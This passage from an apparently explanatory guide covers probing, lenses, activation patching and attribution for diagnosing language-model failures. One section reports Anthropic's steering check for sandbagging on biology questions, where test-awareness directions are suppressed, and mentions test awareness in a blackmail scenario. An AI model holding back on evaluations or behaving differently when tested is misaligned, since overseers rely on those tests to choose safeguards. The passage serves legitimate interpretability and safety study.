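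On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for the control task, but the description lengths differed much more, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word embeddings, which encode each word before any layer processes its context, accuracy was higher for the control task (96.3%) than for the real one (93.7%), yet the control labels took nearly twice as many bits.

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on the word embeddings with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random labels with eight of the designs, while description length was shorter for the real labels with all ten. Changing only the random seed also changed which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy. These results are good evidence for preferring description length when two scores are close, though it requires the engineer to train a series of probes for each layer.

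### Usable information

All these methods depend on the choice of probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build that choice into the definition of information. Let V be the set of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given an activation h, is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach:

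H_V(Y | h) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | h)

The usable information is the amount by which the activation lowers that uncertainty:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

With 50 equally likely locker numbers, H_V(Y) is 5.64 bits. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 1.64 bits, the activation contains 4 bits of linearly usable information about the number.

The older measure, Shannon's mutual information, puts no limit on V, which makes it a poor tool for debugging. Processing can't increase mutual information, and the model computes its activations from the prompt, so no layer can contain more of it than the prompt does. A network that scrambled the prompt reversibly would score as well as one that had found the answer. Xu and colleagues compare this to an encrypted message, which in theory holds the same information as the plain text but is useless to a reader without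 the key. Decrypting the message creates usable information, and a working model does something similar when it moves 47 to the last token.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) distrust probe losses because these losses also vary with the probe's capacity and the complexity of the target. They instead compress activations into a small set of codes and measure the mutual information between the codes, which needs no labelled property. They say the resulting values are meaningful only relative to one another. The method is better suited to broad questions, such as how far ahead a model plans, than to testing whether one particular number is available to the readout.

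### Two baselines

An input-only baseline shows how much of a probe's score comes from the text alone. Villuri and colleagues found that a measure of word overlap reached an AUC of 0.76 on their logic task, and a separate text encoder reached 0.64. The probe reached 0.96, and it still reached 0.90 on invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones.

In a different setting, the model wrote free-form answers and the probes judged whether they were correct. Ten simple features of the answer text matched or beat the probes, so a high probe score there would not have shown any information beyond what a reader could find in the answers.

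The simplest way to use this baseline is to subtract it. If B is an encoding of the input, such as the word embedding, then

gain = score(h) − score(B)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show how this can mislead. Suppose that an activation encodes only the exceptions, such as the fact that "love" is a noun in this sentence. It would score worse than the word embedding, although it holds exactly what the embedding lacks. Their remedy gives B to both probes:

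conditional gain = score(B, h) − score(B, 0)

The 0 stands for a blank list of numbers used in place of the activation. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers when measured by the simple gain. The conditional gain showed that only the information already in the word embedding fades, while the information from context stays. An engineer who relied on the simple gain might look for a fault in layers that work properly.

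A random-weights baseline uses the same architecture without training:

gain = score(trained network) − score(random network)

A probe can score well even on a random network. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones, and a probe for parts of speech still reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% on the trained first layer. Random layers mix in information from neighbouring words, which a probe can use. The description length separated the two networks more clearly, at 294 kilobits for the random one and 192 for the trained one.

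Hewitt and Liang had found an even smaller gap in accuracy, between 96.3% for an untrained network and 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no probe. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It applies the model's own output step to a middle layer:

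logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

W_U is the matrix that normally turns the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Applying it to the activation at layer 20 of a 32-layer model shows what the model would predict if the last 12 layers added nothing. In the locker prompt, an engineer might see that 47 has the highest logit at layer 20 but 31 has the highest at the end, which would make the last layers the obvious place to look.

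The lens cannot memorise labels because it has nothing to train. But it only shows candidates for the next token, whereas a probe can test for any property with labels, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The lens also relies on middle layers storing information in the same format as the last one. If 47 does not appear at layer 12, the model may still hold it there in a different form.

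The tuned lens corrects for the format by adding a learned linear step for each layer:

logits_ℓ = W_U (A_ℓ h_ℓ + c_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and c_ℓ until the result resembles the model's final prediction. This is a drawback for debugging because the tuned lens learns to predict the model's output even when that output is wrong. Barez and colleagues also warn that the lens can hide intermediate steps.

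In 2026, researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which replaces the learned step with a measured one. It calculates how a small change in a layer's activation affects the final layer, averages this over many prompts and positions, and multiplies the activation by the result before applying W_U. It is better suited to tasks with several steps of reasoning. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the network. It still shows only single tokens, so "photo" could refer to a photograph or be the first piece of "photoperiodism".

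### What a high score does not show

If a probe still scores high after these controls, the information is present and a simple classifier can decode it, but the model may not use it. The next section covers models that answer wrongly even though a probe finds the right answer. Models that work well can also contain information they don't use.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. The probe can't have done this by memorising verbs, because the words that signal tense in its test set were absent from its training set.

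Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word embeddings that both networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the scores fell to about 63% but remained nearly equal. In another test, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of a set of artificial strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but probes could still detect it well above chance.

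Recent models also keep information that the task doesn't require. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed three vision-language models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. The answer was a single word, but linear probes on the residual stream recovered the colours and number of the other objects with near-perfect accuracy.

To find out whether a model uses a property, the researcher has to change the activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the probe's direction w from every activation:

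h_new = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label.

A probe predicted with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, when always guessing the most common label would give 59.3%. Yet removing this information from BERT's last layer did not hurt its word predictions, whose accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from losing that specific information. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

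The random control is essential. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions to erase information about grammatical relations between words. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing as many random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so we can learn little about grammar from this result.

A model may use information even if removing it has no measured effect. An earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, or the removal may have been incomplete. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied the same method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and removed the correct answer itself from their activations. The models' accuracy hardly changed, probably because the activations held several copies of the information and the procedure missed some.

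### What a low score does not show

A low score shows that this type of probe, trained on this much data, did not find the information at this layer and token. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to identify which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe scored 89.0%, and an MLP with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. The MLP may have used information that the simple probe could not extract. It may also have learned part of the task itself, since its selectivity was only 1.9 points, against 6.6 for the simple probe.

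*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that when a network encodes a property in a highly nonlinear way, the total information can be high while the usable information is low. Later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to decode what a linear probe can't. Elazar and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a model cannot use a property if a probe for it performs at random. Their argument is stronger near the end of the network, where few nonlinear layers remain.

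Before concluding that Ben's number is missing, the engineer should try other layers and a small MLP with its own control task. It also helps to run the same probe on a checkpoint that answers correctly. If the probe scores 90% there and 33% on the faulty model, the method works, and the faulty model probably retains the numbers but not which person each one belongs to.

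## Telling a missing ability from one the model cannot use

Suppose a probe finds 47 at the last token of the locker prompt and passes all its controls, but the model still answers "31". The model holds Ben's number but doesn't use it, a fault called missing access. A different prompt, a small correction to the readout or a little fine-tuning may fix this. If the model never worked out which number belongs to Ben, the capability is missing, and the model needs more or different training. No single test reliably tells these two faults apart, so engineers combine several.

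### A decision procedure

The logits behind the model's output are the easiest evidence to collect. The engineer runs a few hundred locker prompts and records the logit of every listed number, not just the number the model prints. If the right number nearly always has the second-highest logit, behind the last number in the list, the model has learned the pairing, but a constant bias toward the last number hides it.

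The engineer then trains a probe, compares it with a control task, and tests it on new names. The probe may detect information that is missing from the output scores.

Repeated sampling shows whether the model ever gives the right answer, but the engineer has to compare the success rate with that of guessing. A model that picks one of the three numbers at random has a 98% chance of outputting 47 at least once in ten attempts, so one success shows nothing here. One success would be much stronger evidence on a question with thousands of possible answers.

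Steering can test whether another tendency suppresses the answer. An engineer might subtract the direction for "last number in the list" from the model's activations and see whether accuracy improves. The direction must not encode the answer itself, since adding a "47" direction would make almost any model say 47. Random directions of the same size serve as the control.

Light fine-tuning comes last because it changes the model. A few hundred examples may connect the readout to information the model already holds, but they may also teach the skill from scratch.

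| Test results | Likely fault | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The output scores rank the answers well, but the printed answer is wrong | Missing access: the readout has a constant bias | Correct the bias, or add worked examples to the prompt |
| The probe succeeds, but the output scores are near chance | Missing access: the readout ignores the direction that holds the information | Light fine-tuning |
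| Direct answers are at chance, but answers after written reasoning are often right | The model can do the task in steps but not in one go | Ask for reasoning |
| Steering improves the answers, and random directions do not | Missing access: another tendency suppresses the answer | Look for the cause in the fine-tuning data |
| The model fails every question about a fact, but can complete the training text that contains it | Missing access: the fact is stored in a form that questions do not reach | Retrain on varied versions of the text |
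| Every test fails, and fine-tuning does not carry over to new cases | The capability is probably missing | More or different training |
| Every other test fails, but fine-tuning works on new cases | Undecided: the fine-tuning may have taught the skill | Fine-tune a comparison model in the same way |

### Two kinds of readout failure

The logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues shows why the output scores come first. Their probe separated valid from invalid conclusions very well, but when they prompted Qwen3-0.6B to judge the conclusions, its output was "yes" for all 1,703, of which only 600 were valid.

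To find out where the information was lost, they computed a margin for each trial:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

A model that has to choose between these two words answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. On a balanced set of 1,200 trials, the margin had an AUC of 0.89, so valid conclusions usually got higher margins than invalid ones. But every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the differences between trials never changed the answer.

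This is a miscalibrated readout, like a scale that adds five kilograms to every parcel. The scale still ranks the parcels correctly, but a rule to reject anything over three kilograms would reject them all.

In a misaligned readout, the margin has little to do with the right answer. The margin is the dot product of the final activation and a fixed direction, the difference between the output matrix's rows for YES and NO. If the network encodes validity along another direction, a probe can find it, but the margin hardly varies with it. The margin's AUC is then close to 0.5, and moving the cut-off does not help. If the probe's AUC is also low, there is no sign that the model has worked out the answer in a form that a linear probe can detect.

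Villuri and colleagues corrected the miscalibrated readout by counting an answer as YES only if the margin m exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold on some argument structures and tested it on others. A threshold of about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt also gave an accuracy of about 81%. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero but left the trials' ranking by margin largely unchanged, so they mostly corrected the bias and taught the model little logic. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, accuracy reached 90%. No threshold on the original margin could have achieved this, so the written steps probably added computation.

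Misalignment explained only a small part of the failure. The probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's in this model, and about 0.01 higher in the versions with 4 and 8 billion weights. Most of what the probe found was therefore already in the output probabilities, which some commercial services provide to users who cannot see activations. Without this comparison, researchers may mistake a biased threshold for hidden knowledge.

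The larger models had other output faults. The 8-billion-weight model gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of 1,200 free-form answers. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the two words with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", the margin of the 4-billion-weight model had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The margin ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

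Part of the probe's score came from the wording of the conclusions. An altered sentence can sound implausible by itself, so a probe still scored 0.82 without the premises, compared with 0.96 with them. The premises mattered much more for conclusions in which two participants had swapped roles, where the scores were 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them.

A second task removed this clue. The model had to check the stated final position of an ant after a list of moves on a grid, where right and wrong positions look equally plausible. The model again always said yes. With four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, which suggests a missing capability. With two or three moves, the AUC was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe, so the model had computed part of the answer, but the readout used only some of that information.

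### When the wrong word wins

The locker prompt has many possible answers, and a model can get such tasks wrong in more than one way. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to the first and "banana" to the second. After some filler text, the model has to give the first key's word. The possible answers are about 50 single-token words, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time.

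Errors fall into two types according to the model's most likely next token. In a gating error, that token is not one of the 50 words, which suggests that the model has not treated the prompt as a request for one of them. In a binding error, the model gives the wrong one of the 50 words, often the most recent. With 256 tokens of filler, about 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were binding errors.

On these binding errors, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, the best result in the study. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 39%. In a harder task, where the prompt gives one key three words in turn and asks for the first, the probe reached 35% with 256 tokens of filler and 12% with 512. All these results are well above chance, but as the task gets harder, fewer errors look like the model failing to use information that has reached the end of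 the prompt.

The 74% figure also doesn't show which kind of readout failure occurred. "Apple" may have had the second-highest logit, just behind "banana", in which case a bias towards recent words, rather than a misaligned readout, would explain the error. Or "apple" may have ranked no higher than the other 48 words, which would be a misaligned readout.

Karim and colleagues then restated the correct pairing every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This shows that the model can answer such questions, but not that "apple" had reached the last token in the original run, because the restated line also gives the attention heads a much closer copy to draw from. The study describes controls that insert irrelevant or wrong reminders, but it reports results only for correct reminders.

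The reminders did not help Llama 3.2 3B in the harder task with 2,048 tokens of filler, where accuracy stayed below 1%. The model had largely stopped giving any of the 50 words. This kind of gating error needs a clearer prompt or training on the answer format.

### Facts missing from a thousand answers

The locker prompt contains the answer, but when asked who made a certain bus, the model has to draw the answer from its weights. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of knowledge in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

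For each question, they collected 1,000 sampled answers and the model's single most likely one, and added the right answer by hand if it was absent. They then measured how well a scoring method separates right answers from wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of producing an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained on other questions to judge whether an answer is correct. If the internal K is clearly higher than every external K they tried, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

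One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of producing each answer was higher for the right one in three pairs. The "True" test scored the right answer higher in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

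Across all questions and models, the probe's K averaged 40% higher than the best external K. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, mainly because Llama was good at judging answers when asked directly. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition that excludes questions where the model gave the answer in other words.

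Repeated sampling can therefore miss information that a probe detects, which also limits its use as a remedy. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Manually adding the correct answers that were missing from the samples would have raised it to 32.0%.

The result is evidence that the model can recognize a correct answer, which is easier than recalling one. The probe uses activations that the model computes after reading both the question and a proposed answer. Once "Volvo Buses" is in the text, the activations may reflect that it fits a question about a bus, even if the activations for the question alone do not indicate that name. An engineer can use such a probe to select answers, but cannot conclude from it that a small change to the readout would make the model produce them.

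### Other models' failures as a baseline

Many studies of hidden knowledge train a probe to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. The probe could succeed because the model holds information about what it knows, or simply because some questions are hard for every model. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second, simpler explanation.

One study tested whether six models could name a word from its definition, using 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words. A word counted as a failure if the model missed it in all 21 attempts. In four of the models, a probe trained on the activations predicted these failures with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.72. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same word, used alone, predicted them much better, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93.

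The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the other models' results come from many attempts at the same word, while the probe uses a single pass. But it shows that a probe can predict errors without finding anything specific to the model. The probe may detect only that a word is rare or that its definition is vague. For the Chinese words, a few simple features such as frequency and length also beat every probe.

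Predicting success or failure across different questions is therefore much weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. The problem affects the results of Gekhman and colleagues less, because they compare answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. It also doesn't explain the results of Karim and colleagues, because difficulty alone can't reveal which of 50 words the prompt paired with a key. An engineer should run the same questions on a few other models and check that the probe predicts something beyond those models' errors.

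Xia and colleagues also found good evidence that a model can store a word it fails to retrieve, though the evidence came from prompting. After a model had failed 21 times, they gave it the first letter of the English word. It then produced the word at least once in 20 tries in 61.6% of cases, compared with 11.2% when it had 20 more tries without the letter. A wrong first letter lowered the rate to 4.8%. The models never produced an invented word when given its first letter, so the letter seems to help only with words a model has stored.

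A first letter also narrows the search, so the model may have gone through stored words until one fitted both the definition and the letter. To test this, Xia and colleagues compared the right word with other real words that fitted the definition about equally well. Given a first letter, the model produced the right word in 62% of cases and the alternative in 33%. This favours retrieval, but the English comparison covers only 44 items, and the Chinese one found no clear difference. Either way, the words were in the model's vocabulary and a suitable prompt could elicit them.

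### How training puts facts out of reach

The experiments so far used models that were already trained, so they cannot show how the gap arose. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created such a gap deliberately. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the other half.

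When trained on one biography per person, the model could reproduce the texts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. A larger model with 682 million weights, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, did no better. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

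In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe placed right after the person's name predicted the employer no better than guessing. Probes still failed after the birth date, the city and the university, and became accurate only at the word immediately before the employer. The model had tied the employer to the whole preceding text. In the model trained on varied biographies, probes could predict nearly all six facts right after the name. A question supplies only the name, so only the second model could answer it.

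The decision procedure cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model never learned the fact. Either way, a probe on the question and sampling both find nothing, and fine-tuning fails. The engineer can tell the two cases apart by giving the model the opening of the original training text and letting it continue. If it names the employer, the fact is in the weights.

Fine-tuning on questions, the usual remedy for missing access, comes too late here. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting important texts in several ways before pretraining, which a small language model can do. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining also helped, giving 86.6% accuracy on the test half even when each biography appeared in only one version. Varied texts about some people also improved answers about others whose biographies appeared in only one version, so rewriting everything may not be necessary.

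Bad rewards can have a similar effect on skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24 but which was labeled 48 in training. The model repeatedly derived 24 in its written reasoning, then gave 48 as its final answer. It could solve the problem, but training had taught it to give the wrong answer.

### Fine-tuning may teach what it is meant to reveal

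If a model fails a task and then succeeds after fine-tuning on 200 examples, the success alone doesn't show whether the examples taught it the ability or taught it to use an ability it already had.

For facts, testing on items left out of fine-tuning solves most of the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned a model on questions about half of the people in their dataset. Those questions give no information about where the other half work, so when the model names their employers correctly, it must have learned them from the biographies.

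This control is much weaker for skills. Examples of addition can teach a rule that works on new sums, and examples of locker prompts can teach a model to match names with numbers. Success on new names then shows that the model has learned the rule, but not whether it learned the rule before seeing the examples or from them.

The engineer can give the same fine-tuning to a comparison model of the same size that is unlikely to have the skill, such as an early checkpoint, and plot accuracy against the number of examples for both. If the original model reaches 90% after 20 examples and the comparison model needs 2,000, the original probably had most of the skill already. If they improve at the same pace, the fine-tuning probably taught it. The early checkpoint may learn everything more slowly, so to check for this, the engineer should also fine-tune both models on an unrelated new task.

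It also helps to keep the intervention small. Villuri and colleagues changed one threshold. Adjusting a single number can't teach a model logic, so the jump to 81% must have come from information the model already had. A small set of examples that teach only the answer format is the next best choice. Fine-tuning every weight on thousands of worked solutions reveals the least about what the model could do before.

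A failed attempt proves little on its own. In the biography experiment, fine-tuning failed on facts that were certainly in the weights.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 biology check

A model may also perform below its ability because it refuses or because it holds back during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters for safety because developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used steering to look for this kind of underperformance on two sets of biology questions, one on laboratory protocols and one on molecular cloning.

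The researchers recorded activations on pairs of prompts, one indicating that the model was in a test and one that it was not, and subtracted one from the other to get several directions for test awareness. They suppressed each of these directions, and others for refusal, while the model answered the questions. As a control, they did the same with directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to tests or refusal, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

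Suppressing test awareness or refusal did not significantly change accuracy on either set of questions. If either tendency had been lowering accuracy, suppressing it should have raised the scores, so this result is some evidence that the scores reflected what the model could do.

How much this evidence counts depends on whether the steering worked. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, suppressing one of the test-awareness directions made the model misbehave more, while random directions had much smaller effects. The intervention was therefore strong enough to change behaviour. When Anthropic examined the activations in a blackmail scenario, signs of unspoken test awareness had fallen but were still fairly common. The researchers could not steer much more strongly without producing abnormal outputs.

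The biology questions were also separate from the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic's safety policy requires. The check is evidence against sandbagging on these questions, but a model could hold back through a mechanism that the chosen directions do not capture.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or access?

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved how well language models reason, but researchers disagree about whether it gives the models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on both sides.

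Much of the argument is about a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and reinforcement learning raises this to 50%. If each model gets 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once and the trained model will almost certainly do so, so the difference between them nearly disappears.

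According to the survey, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models caught up with their trained versions when both had many attempts. They concluded that the training had only made existing solutions more likely. Several later studies found that reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers, while supervised fine-tuning widens it.

Studies of activations support a similar view. Venhoff and colleagues argued in 2025 that base models already have basic reasoning skills and that reasoning models learn when to use them. Another group reported that base models already contain directions linked to backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. These findings suggest that base models have the parts needed for reasoning, though a model can have all the parts of a skill without being able to combine them.

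Liu and colleagues, by contrast, reported that after reinforcement learning, models produced solutions that were absent from the base model's answers. Experiments with artificial tasks may explain the disagreement. In these experiments, reinforcement learning taught a model to combine basic skills in ways that carried over to new problems if supervised fine-tuning had first taught it those skills separately. Models fine-tuned on complete solutions instead generalised poorly. Whether reinforcement learning adds an ability may therefore depend on what the model learned beforehand.

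Part of the dispute is also about what counts as having an ability. If a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average. A test with 256 samples would almost certainly find no solution. One researcher could say that the model has the ability because it can do every step, and another that it lacks the ability because it almost never solves the whole problem. Pass@k can also overstate ability, since a model given many attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer may guess it.

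For debugging, the success rate is more useful than the label "missing" or "unusable". If the base model solves a problem in a few of every hundred attempts, reinforcement learning has correct answers to reward and can make them more common. If it solves none in thousands, the engineer should first find out which step fails and train the model on that step.

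## Finding the step where the computation goes wrong

A probe may find 47 in the middle layers of a network that still answers "31". A later step then loses or overrides the number. A 32-layer model has 64 attention and MLP blocks, each acting at every token, so there are many places to look. Engineers narrow the search by changing activations while the model runs and measuring how the answer changes.

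### Activation patching

Activation patching compares a run that ends in the right answer with one that ends in the wrong answer. Suppose that the model gets the locker prompt right when Ben comes last in the list, but not when he comes in the middle. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. The engineer runs the model on "Ana has locker 12, Cleo has locker 31, Ben has locker 47. Ben's locker is number" and saves all the activations. This is the clean run.
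2. The engineer runs the model on the version with Ben in the middle. Researchers call this the corrupted run, because they usually create it by altering a prompt that works.
3. The engineer runs the second prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. Every later layer then works from the copy.
4. The engineer measures how far the answer has moved.

A good measure is the logit of 47 minus the logit of 31. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences to probabilities. A component that adds 2 to the answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

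To compare patches, engineers put the result on a common scale:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run and −2.0 in the corrupted run. After the engineer copies the last token's activation at layer 20, it is 2.5:

effect = (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75

The copy closes three quarters of the gap. It may not close the rest because later attention blocks still read the unpatched tokens, where 31 comes last. An effect of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and a negative effect means it made the answer worse. If the two runs score almost the same, the formula divides by a tiny number, so the result means little.

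The engineer learns little from one patch, so they repeat the experiment at every layer. If the effect at the last token is 0.05 at layer 16 and 0.75 at layer 20, the blocks in between bring most of the difference to that token. Patches at later layers will also have a large effect, because each copied activation already includes the results of the layers before it. The engineer therefore investigates the layers where the effect starts to rise.

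The engineer can then patch the output of individual blocks and attention heads. Path patching is more precise because it passes the copied activation to only one later component, which shows whether a head affects the answer directly or through another head.

### Breaking a run that works

Patching also works in the other direction, by copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether the model needs that component to get the answer right, whereas the locker experiment tested whether the component was enough to correct a wrong answer.

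Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching in the two directions can give different results. Suppose a late block can pick out 47 only if one head supplies the name in the question and another supplies the pairings from the list. Repairing either head alone in the corrupted run does not restore the answer, but damaging either one in the clean run makes the answer wrong. If two heads each supply the number independently, repairing one is enough to restore the answer, and damaging one does no harm. Engineers who patch in only one direction can therefore miss components involved in the computation.

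Ablation removes a component's contribution without using a second prompt. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts, which is usually better because zero is not a neutral value for most components.

Ablation removes everything a component does. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a block may help the model recognise English, a landmark or a request for a place, and removing any of these could spoil the answer. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

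### Answers that the last layers override

The previous section described models that gave the most recent word in a prompt when the question was about an earlier one. Karim and colleagues used patching on about 160 pairs of clean and corrupted runs to find where this error arises. In all three model families they tested, late attention blocks restored the right word, while late MLP blocks worked against it. For these errors, it would make sense to examine the late MLP blocks before changing how the model processes the prompt.

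Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler failure in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as "p" in "apple". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, yet most models did little better than chance, and Qwen2.5-3B nearly always output 1.

Probes could predict the right count with more than 80% accuracy from the last token of the word, but consistently with less than 80% from the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Some of the information had therefore been lost between these two tokens. Patching showed only small effects spread over many layers, with no attention head that specialised in carrying the information.

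Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to locate a second loss near the output. At each stage, they measured how much more probability the model gave to its eventual wrong answer than to the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP block, 9 in the last attention block and 8 in the last MLP block. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, almost all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP block.

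Datta and colleagues conclude that these blocks suppress the right answer. The measurements fit that account, but the gap would also grow if a block raised the probability of "1" for every word, a constant bias that an engineer could correct with a threshold. Patching gave some support for suppression, since one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B had an effect of about −0.10 to −0.15. Datta and colleagues did not test a fix, so it is unclear how much accuracy would improve if these blocks stopped interfering.

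### Estimating an ablation from the gradient

Ablating one component takes one extra run of the model. This is practical for 64 blocks, but not for the 2 million latents in the sparse autoencoder that Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) typically use in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. To find the latents behind a fine-tuned model's bad answers, they estimated the effect of each ablation from the gradient, a method called attribution.

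Let a be the activation, ā its average over many prompts, and d the direction of one latent. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, where the loss is −ln of the probability of the answer that the model gave. Mean ablation moves the activation along d back to its average. If the gradient stays constant along the way, the loss changes by

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

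Suppose the model answers "31" and the latent for "last number in the list" has a value of 3.0, against an average of 0.5. If the gradient along its direction is −0.4, the attribution is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0. Ablating the latent should then raise the loss on "31" by about 1.0, dividing that answer's probability by about 2.7. One backward pass gives the gradient for every latent, so the engineer can rank all 2 million and ablate only the top few.

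Both factors matter because a latent with a steep gradient could change the answer if it were active, but it did not cause the answer if it is at its average value on this prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore suggest computing attribution on answers that the model itself produced.

The estimate fails when the gradient changes between the current value and the average. Suppose the probability of "31" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the latent's value. If x is 8 and its average is 0, the probability is 0.9997, so the loss is almost flat and the gradient is only −0.00034. The attribution is 0.00034 × 8 = 0.0027. But ablating the latent would lower the probability to 0.5 and raise the loss by 0.69, about 260 times the attribution.

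This is saturation, which also stops an extreme attention head from learning. It can hide the feature that made the model so confident. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the current value and the average value. The logit difference rises steadily with x, so using it instead of the loss would also work in this example, but it would not help with saturation inside an attention head.

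### Attribution graphs and the misreported tool result

Attribution to the output shows which features mattered, but not how they affected one another. An attribution graph adds the links between them. Its nodes are the features active on one prompt, each at a particular token, and each link estimates how much one feature contributed to another. Researchers follow the strongest links backwards from the output to the words in the prompt. Each graph explains only one output on one prompt.

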